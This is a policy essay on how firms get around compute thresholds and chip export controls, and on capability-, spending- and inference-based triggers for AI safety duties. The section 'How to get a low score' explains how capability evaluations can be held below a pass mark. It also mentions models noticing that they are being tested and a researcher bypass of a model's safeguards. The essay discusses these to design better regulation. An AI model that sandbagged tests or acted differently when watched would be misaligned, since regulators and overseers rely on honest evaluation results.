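In a notification zone, firms just below a limit may go ahead but have to tell the regulator first. BIS created one for chips in 2023. Such a zone puts little burden on either side, and it lets officials see where designs are clustering before large sales are made through a gap in the rule.

Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to fall just below the notification zone. Harju and colleagues' findings suggest that such a zone may fail because firms can find it worthwhile to avoid paperwork alone. Nvidia also had another reason to avoid notification, since BIS could object to the sale. Firms would have less reason to avoid a zone that only gathers information, but officials would need a separate power to act on what they learned.

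For models, the reporting zone could start at a tenth of the compute threshold. Developers in the zone would file one page stating their planned compute, how they count it, and any outside model whose outputs they will train on. Regulators would then know which developers were close to the threshold and which of those were relying on distillation.

### Faster updates and case-by-case designation

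A workaround is worth less if it will not last. Nvidia had about a year to sell the A800 and H800 before BIS changed the rule, which was long enough to profit from them. BIS's letter on the H20 left Nvidia facing large charges for stock it could no longer use. The risk of such a loss probably does more than any clause in the regulations to discourage firms from designing another chip just under the limit.

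Legislatures have given AI regulators different amounts of freedom to update compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. SB 1047 would have let a California agency reset its threshold starting in 2027, while SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature. An earlier draft of SB 1047 covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That definition would have kept pace with more efficient training without amendment, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance.

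Letting an agency change a threshold quickly can also weaken a rule. Developers just above the threshold have an incentive to lobby for a higher one, and an agency can raise it with less public debate than a legislature can. Requiring a short notice period and published reasons would slow the agency slightly but give companies time to plan a data centre or a product.

Designation means naming one company, product or model as covered even though it falls below the general limit. The Commission can do this for a model, and BIS does it for organisations through the Entity List. Designation works against almost any technical workaround, because a developer that stays at 9 × 10^24 operations cannot be sure it has escaped the rules. It can also spare harmless firms, since officials can cover one firm without lowering the limit for everyone.

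Officials can use this freedom for other purposes. BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, and by August the government had agreed to license the same chip for a share of the revenue. A company could reasonably conclude from this that its treatment would depend on what it could offer. Designation is safer if the law lists the grounds for it, requires written reasons and lets the company appeal to someone outside the agency.

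### General anti-avoidance clauses

Tax law has a broader remedy for unforeseen workarounds. Under a general anti-avoidance rule, authorities can disregard an arrangement that complies with every specific provision but abuses their purpose. Canada has had such a rule since 1988, in section 245 of its Income Tax Act. If export law had a similar rule, the three main tests in Canada's version would apply to Nvidia's A800 roughly as follows.

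| Test | Canadian wording | The A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | "a reduction, avoidance or deferral of tax" | Nvidia no longer needed a licence |
| Purpose | The benefit was "one of the main purposes" | Slower links had no other evident purpose |
| Abuse | "a misuse of the provisions" or "an abuse having regard to those provisions" | China got the fast processors that BIS had meant to restrict |

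If a transaction meets all three tests, the authorities work out the tax "as is reasonable in the circumstances" to remove the benefit. An arrangement "significantly lacking in economic substance" is more likely to count as abuse. An AI example might be a shell company with no staff that rents chips for its parent.

The third test requires knowing the law's purpose. David Dodge, a senior finance official when Canada introduced the rule, thought it logical to determine a provision's scope by referring to Parliament's intention (quoted in Canadian Chamber of Commerce, 2023). A similar clause would have been much harder to apply to the H20 than to the A800, because BIS's aim in 2023 was unclear. Such a clause would suit SB 53 better, because the legislature stated its aims in the law's findings.

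Canada's tax authorities considered the rule at the audit stage in about 1,600 cases between 1988 and March 2021 and applied it in 80 percent of them, according to the Government of Canada's 2022 consultation paper, *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*. In the six fiscal years to 2021, they used it to assess C$4.1 billion in tax. In the Canada Revenue Agency's *Follow-up to the appearance by the Department of Finance* (2024), a finance official points out that taxpayers can challenge such assessments, and the agency does not track how much it collects under the rule. The rule's largest effect may be that advisers abandoned schemes because of it, but nobody can count those schemes.

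The courts have been less favourable. By September 2013, the government had won 28 of 54 litigated cases, according to International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule*. Tax lawyers Mihailovich and Vandale defended the rule's record in *Concern Grows Over Canada's Mission to Update Tax Avoidance Rule*, noting that the authorities had lost only 24 cases after raising it more than 1,300 times. That comparison is too generous, because most of those disputes never reached a judgment. The consultation paper also concedes that the rule did not end the cycle of the government closing one gap and advisers finding another.

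Mixed motives were a recurring problem for Canada's tax-avoidance rule. Until 2024, the rule did not apply if a transaction was "primarily" for genuine purposes other than saving tax. When Canadian Pacific borrowed Australian dollars partly for a tax advantage, the court found no avoidance because the loan's main purpose was to raise money. If the company had first borrowed in another currency and then switched to Australian dollars, the rule might have applied to the second step. A developer that trains a smaller model both to cut running costs and to stay below 10^26 operations would be in a similar position. Under Canada's present wording, "one of the main purposes", the authorities could more easily show an avoidance purpose, and the decision would then depend on whether the model defeated the law's aim.

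Lawyers object that such clauses make it hard to predict which conduct is lawful. The government's finance official partly agreed, telling Canada's Senate that the rule necessarily creates some uncertainty because it applies to people who have technically complied. Court decisions have reduced that uncertainty, but only over decades and dozens of cases. AI law has few judgments to build on, and the technology it regulates may change before the first appeal is decided.

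The objection is even stronger for export controls. A tax authority can recalculate a bill years later, but BIS cannot retrieve a chip from Shanghai, so it could only punish the seller for a sale that the published limits allowed. In a developer law, the clause could instead require the developer to start testing and reporting on its model, which would be much fairer to a company that had misjudged whether the law applied.

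The safeguards in Canada's general anti-avoidance rule for tax would suit AI law too. Since 2024, taxpayers have faced a penalty of 25 percent of the denied tax benefit unless they disclosed the transaction under the Act's reporting rules or reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an almost identical one. This gives companies a reason to tell the authorities early. A committee from three government departments also reviews each use of the rule, but auditors found that 33 percent of its decisions in the period they examined had no documentation. The Tax Court later ordered the Canada Revenue Agency to disclose committee papers to a taxpayer, according to Canadian Accountant's *Tax Court orders CRA to release GAAR committee reports*.

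### Attacking a draft on paper

Many gaps in a law are easier to find before it passes. Yew and colleagues borrow red teaming from computer security, where a friendly team attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. When the target is a law, the team looks for lawful and profitable ways to defeat the law's purpose. Yew and colleagues applied the method to the EU AI Act after its adoption, and they cite an earlier exercise on SB 1047.

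In Slemrod's account, tax liability usually depends on who acts, what they sell, where and when. This is a useful checklist for compute rules, which have the same weak points: a subsidiary buys the chip, a designer alters its specifications, a customer uses it in another country, or a developer moves computation from training to inference. For each term in a draft, the red team would look for the cheapest change that takes a firm outside it and compare that change's estimated cost with the cost of complying. The 2022 chip rule would have failed this test quickly, since anyone with the A100's data sheet could have seen that slower links would exempt the chip.

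Yew and colleagues recommend a different repair for each kind of gap in the AI Act:

- For firms that claim to be outside its scope, lawmakers should state that adding a human reviewer or a layer of ordinary software does not take an AI system out of the law.
- For firms that misuse exemptions, technical standards should specify what a developer has to release, and under what licence, to count as open source.
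- For firms that seek a lighter category, they suggest risk assessments by independent third parties, and standards for counting operations when training is spread over many devices.

The last repair matters because developers who train across many devices might plausibly say that they cannot measure their compute. Third-party assessment is the most expensive of these ideas, and the Act notes that certifiers still lack experience. Yew and colleagues also mention a more drastic proposal, extending the Act to all software, but think it may lack public support. That would end arguments about what counts as AI, but it would also regulate many harmless programs.

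The people best able to find gaps through red teaming often work for companies that would profit from them, and publishing a list of weaknesses also shows others how to exploit them. Yew and colleagues accept that written laws may always contain loopholes and that some lead to useful innovation. A legislature might therefore choose to leave a known gap open.

### Matching techniques to workarounds

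| Technique | Workaround it answers | What firms can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered duties | Stopping just below a threshold | Stop below the most burdensome step | More complicated law |
| Adding up connected activity | Splitting a rental or training run | Use suppliers who know nothing of each other | Collecting data on many customers |
| Looking through to the parent | Buying through subsidiaries | Sell shares to fall below an ownership test | Ownership checks and foreign retaliation |
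| Controlling use | Renting abroad, or changing use after delivery | Misdescribe the work, which is evasion | Continuous monitoring |
| Several metrics joined by "or" | Weakening one feature of a chip | Improve a feature that nobody measures | Catches harmless products |
| Notification zone | Near-limit chips and models | Stay below the zone | Small, if notification is simple |
| Fast updates | Repeated redesign | Sell quickly before the change | Less certainty for investors, and easier lobbying |
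| Designation | Capable models below a compute threshold | Keep the model's abilities quiet | Political or arbitrary use |
| General anti-avoidance clause | Arrangements that nobody foresaw | Show a genuine commercial purpose | Unpredictable law and slow litigation |
| Red teaming a draft | Gaps visible in the wording | Find gaps that the red team missed | Time, and publicity for weaknesses |

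## Triggering safety duties by capability instead of compute

A capability trigger bases a developer's safety duties on what its model can do, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, however little compute the training took. A company that distilled its model from a larger one, or shared the training with another firm, would have the same duties as a company that did all the training itself.

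Under a capability threshold, a developer could avoid the duties by reducing its model's ability to attack networks, which is the kind of result the law is meant to produce. Cutting FLOPs to stay below a compute threshold may leave the model equally dangerous. But a capability threshold has this advantage only if the tests measure the model's real ability. A FLOP count is mostly arithmetic, while a test score depends on how someone runs the test, and the developer usually knows more about its model than anyone checking it.

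### From a dangerous ability to a legal duty

A legislature worried about hacking would first have to define the ability precisely enough to test. "Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help" might be testable, but "dangerous cyber capability" is too vague. Regulators would then need a test and a threshold, for example working attacks on at least 20 of 100 programs, each containing an unpublished flaw so that a model cannot have learned the answers in training. The law would also have to specify who runs the test and when, perhaps an accredited evaluator before release and after every major upgrade. The developer of a model that reached the threshold would have duties such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, blocking dangerous requests and reporting incidents.

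The leading laboratories already tie safeguards to capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needed them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked similarly. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model could do so.

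Lawmakers could copy that approach and apply the safety duties unless the developer can show that its model lacks the capability. BIS did something similar when it required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was restricted.

A weakness of using the laboratories' frameworks as law is that the companies write them and can rewrite them. OpenAI's 2025 version said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Three states have enacted laws on such frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal rules from the advocacy group ARI. California's law lets large developers choose their own capability levels.

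### Designation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already has a capability trigger and uses its threshold of 10^25 operations as a proxy for capability. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if suitable technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Act defines high impact by comparison with the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the field advances.

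A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition. Read literally, this applies even to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, if the company's own tests show that it matches the most advanced models. But Article 51 does not specify a test or a score, so the company could reasonably say that it does not know whether its model meets the condition, and it would have even less to report if it never ran the tests.

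The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
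- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Recital 111 of the Act calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive. The Commission could designate a powerful model with few users, or possibly a less powerful one that much of the economy relies on.

A French start-up might distil a coding model using 6 × 10^24 operations, and outside researchers might find that the model attacks corporate networks as well as the best models do. The panel could alert the Commission, which could designate the model and add it to a public list. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the start-up could ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refused, the start-up would have to wait another six months before asking again.

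The compute threshold still decides who has to provide the evidence. Above 10^25 operations, the provider has to persuade the Commission that its model is harmless, while below it the Commission has to collect evidence itself, probably after the release, about a model it may never have heard of. The Commission's system for doing this is new. Its scientific panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), and the AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). Accidents may provide evidence sooner than benchmarks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in October, ten weeks after the Commission's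 enforcement powers began.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market because of what it believed they could do. It had not published a test or a pass mark, and Congress had not passed a law for the purpose.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would review "covered frontier models" before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order did not define this term. The National Security Agency was to identify such models with classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen called the definition the order's most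 consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few cybersecurity partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could get the models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

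Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. One finding included code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

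Anthropic ran those tests itself and badly needed that result. Still, the dispute raises a problem for any capability trigger. If the trigger is the ability itself, the government had grounds to act against Fable 5, but also against half a dozen older models. If the trigger is only the gain over existing tools, each dangerous release makes the next one easier to justify.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, found the government's authority plausible but uncertain. The letter was of the same type that BIS had used against the H20 chip. Rozenshtein distinguished three things it might control:

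- The model's parameters fit export law best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees.
- Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to justify, since US export law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export.

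Chinese companies had relied on much the same gap to rent chips. After Bloomberg published the letter, an essay in the Harvard Law Review said it was unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until 8 July for approval to release it generally.

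Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of another such letter has made the voluntary framework compulsory in practice. His organisation, the Center for American Progress, often opposes the administration, but Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House science office, reached the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models covered by the framework as one of the unknowns.

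Discretion of this kind is very hard for developers to evade because they cannot design a model to fall just below a secret standard. The government's action also took effect within hours, whereas BIS took a year to restrict the A800. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and it was fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract at the time. A company might conclude that good relations with Washington protect it better than a safe model does. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and wanted Congress to write a proper procedure. Anthropic has also asked for a law that lets the government block unsafe releases, with outside assessment and protection against favouritism.

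Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise in which the government keeps the tests classified, so that nobody can train a model on the answers, but publishes the compute or capability screen it uses to decide which models to review.

### How to get a low score

A published capability trigger would again give developers a threshold to stay below. Suppose the hacking test has 100 programs and a pass mark of 20, and a model produces a working attack in 2 percent of its attempts. If attempts are independent and every program is equally hard, the model's expected score after n attempts at each program is 100 × (1 − 0.98^n).

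| Attempts at each program | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 64 |

With the same model, a developer that allows ten attempts will probably stay below the threshold, while one that allows 50 will far exceed it. Fifty is more realistic because a real attacker can see whether an attack worked and will keep trying. But a developer can lawfully choose ten if the law does not fix the number of attempts.

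Test results depend on the evaluator's skill as well as persistence. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates that better prompts, tools and light fine-tuning often improve a model as much as five times more training compute would, and sometimes more than 20 times. An evaluator who gives a model plain instructions and no tools may be testing a much weaker system than a criminal could build from it.

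Developers can also choose which version to submit. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 would score far lower on a hacking test because its filters would block most of the tasks. Someone who stole the parameters could run the model without those filters. A law should therefore require one test of the model without safeguards, to decide whether duties apply, and a separate test of the safeguards, to decide whether the developer has met those duties.

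Testing models one at a time can also miss risks that come from combining them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a company with two models that might be dangerous together: a highly capable agent that has no information about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each could score low when tested alone.

If the developer picks and pays the evaluator, evaluators who find few problems will tend to get more work. The regulator could assign evaluators instead, though there may not be enough qualified ones. Results are also harder to interpret when a model detects signs of a test, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

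Capability tests are hard to time, even for an honest developer. A model can't be fully tested until it exists, and by then the company may already be using it internally. The result also goes out of date when the developer adds tools, fine-tunes the model or lets it reason for longer. Anthropic's 2024 policy addressed this by requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A capability-based rule may therefore still need compute to determine when to retest. Retesting requirements don't help once a developer has published its model's parameters, because users can then improve the model without telling anyone.

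Probably the most serious objection, raised by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings legal duties. This matters because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Compute thresholds don't create the same incentive, because a company needs to know its compute budget anyway. The remedy is to require testing regardless of the results, but the law then needs another criterion for who has to test.

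### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the best available measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, but too crude to determine what a developer should then do about the risks. They proposed testing the capabilities of any model above a compute threshold and using the results to decide which safeguards it needed.

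Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called existing thresholds shortsighted. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because developers keep finding ways to make small models perform better. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

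The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since neither treats compute as a measure of danger. They disagree mainly about dangerous models below the threshold. If a compute filter decides which models are tested, the heavier duties apply only to models that have both enough compute and a dangerous ability. Firms can therefore still avoid those duties by any method that keeps training compute below the threshold. With a filter at 10^25 operations, DeepSeek's R1 would have been exempt from the tests.

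Regulators could lower the filter to 10^24 and ask for only a short test at that level. That would cover R1, but also many harmless models, and evaluators are scarce. The lower filter would still miss some dangerous models because of the extra inference that Pistillo and Villalobos describe.

Counting compute is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Much of the new model's ability comes from the old one, but its compute total includes none of the old model's training.

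### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to the company instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to all of the company's frontier work, including how it protects its algorithms and screens its staff.

The best example in the argument for entity-based regulation is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Entity-based regulation would apply to OpenAI as a company, so nobody would have to decide whether o1-mini itself qualifies. Nor would anyone have to decide when an update becomes a new model, since the company would report on all its models at regular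 intervals. A test based on spending would also cover a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue, which California's revenue test does not.

A firm might split its spending among several companies to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already look through such arrangements in company, labour and banking law, and that splitting would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their answer is convincing for splitting but less so for the definition of research. A company with $1.1 billion of costs could reclassify some of its researchers' work as product engineering. Companies routinely do the reverse, classifying engineering as research, to claim tax credits.

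They worry more about small developers. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders won't cover those models. They admit they have no very good answer to this. DeepSeek became a serious competitor with a training run that cost a few million dollars in computing time, although its total spending was much higher.

A 2026 proposal in Lawfare would go further by requiring all frontier developers to follow the rules of an industry body. The body could enforce its rules directly, and developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to federal court. It could update its tests faster than a legislature could, but its members would write the tests for their own products.

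### Rules for inference

Duties could also depend on how people run a model. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already had a commercial basis. For example, AI companies count the tokens each customer uses for billing and can limit how fast an account sends requests. A regulator could require these companies to investigate any customer that uses an extraordinary amount of computation on hacking tasks.

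This would address the main weakness of training thresholds, because the bill rises with the extra reasoning that makes a small model powerful. But a customer can spread requests over many accounts, and the measure only works if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. His ratings cover the big commercial services, so they are of little use for judging someone who runs a downloaded model on private servers. They are also mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven mechanisms they both assessed.

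### One design with three triggers

The weaknesses of compute, capability and spending differ enough that a law could usefully join all three with "or". Under the following design, a developer has safety duties if it meets any one condition, counting its affiliates and anyone acting in concert with it:

- **Compute.** It has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, counted by the European Commission's method.
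- **Capability.** One of its models reaches a published level of a named dangerous ability. The regulator assigns the evaluator, who tests the model without safeguards and with the tools and number of attempts a serious attacker would use.
- **Spending.** It spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

Developers would register any model above 10^24 operations, and the regulator could test any registered or publicly available model. The duties would cover all of a developer's models, including those it uses only internally. The law would apply to developers that are based in the jurisdiction or offer models there.

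| Workaround | Does the design stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near-limit chips, networks of weaker chips, rented chips, purchases through affiliates | No | It does not restrict access to chips |
| Splitting training between sister companies | Yes | Their compute and spending count together |
| Passing a model to an unconnected company for more training | Partly | Each may stay below the compute and spending limits, so it depends on a test |
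| Distillation or model expansion by a large developer | Yes | The developer already has duties for all its models |
| Distillation or model expansion by a small developer | Partly | Only the capability condition can apply |
| Extra inference | Partly | The test must allow as much inference as an attacker would use |
| Keeping a model in-house | Yes, for developers based in the territory | Duties do not depend on release |
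| Withholding a model from the territory | No, for foreign developers | The law does not apply to them |
| Open-source or research label | Yes | The design has no such exemptions, which is hard on academics |

Capability tests come too late for export controls (the first row), because officials must decide whether a chip may leave the country before anyone knows what a buyer will train on it. But the design would still count operations the same way on an H20, an Ascend or a rented Blackwell, so none of the hardware workarounds would help a developer escape safety duties.

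Almost any company that spends $1 billion a year on frontier AI will meet the compute condition first, so the spending condition adds little. Pistillo and Villalobos put the price of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, which implies that a run of 10^25 costs about $10 million. The spending condition would matter mainly if future methods needed much less training compute.

Most of the remaining avoidance would come from small developers. A start-up that spends $80 million a year and distils a model with 6 × 10^24 operations stays below both numerical limits, but it has to register the model, so the regulator knows to test it. If the start-up uses only 8 × 10^23 operations, it does not have to register. The regulator would then learn of the model only when the company released it or after someone misused it. Lowering the registration threshold would help until training became more efficient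 again.

The design is weakest against a foreign developer that publishes a small, capable model for anyone to download. The developer comes under the law by offering the model in the territory, and the regulator can then test the model, designate it and impose a fine. But a company with no staff or assets there may never pay. Even if it pays and takes the model down, people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies.
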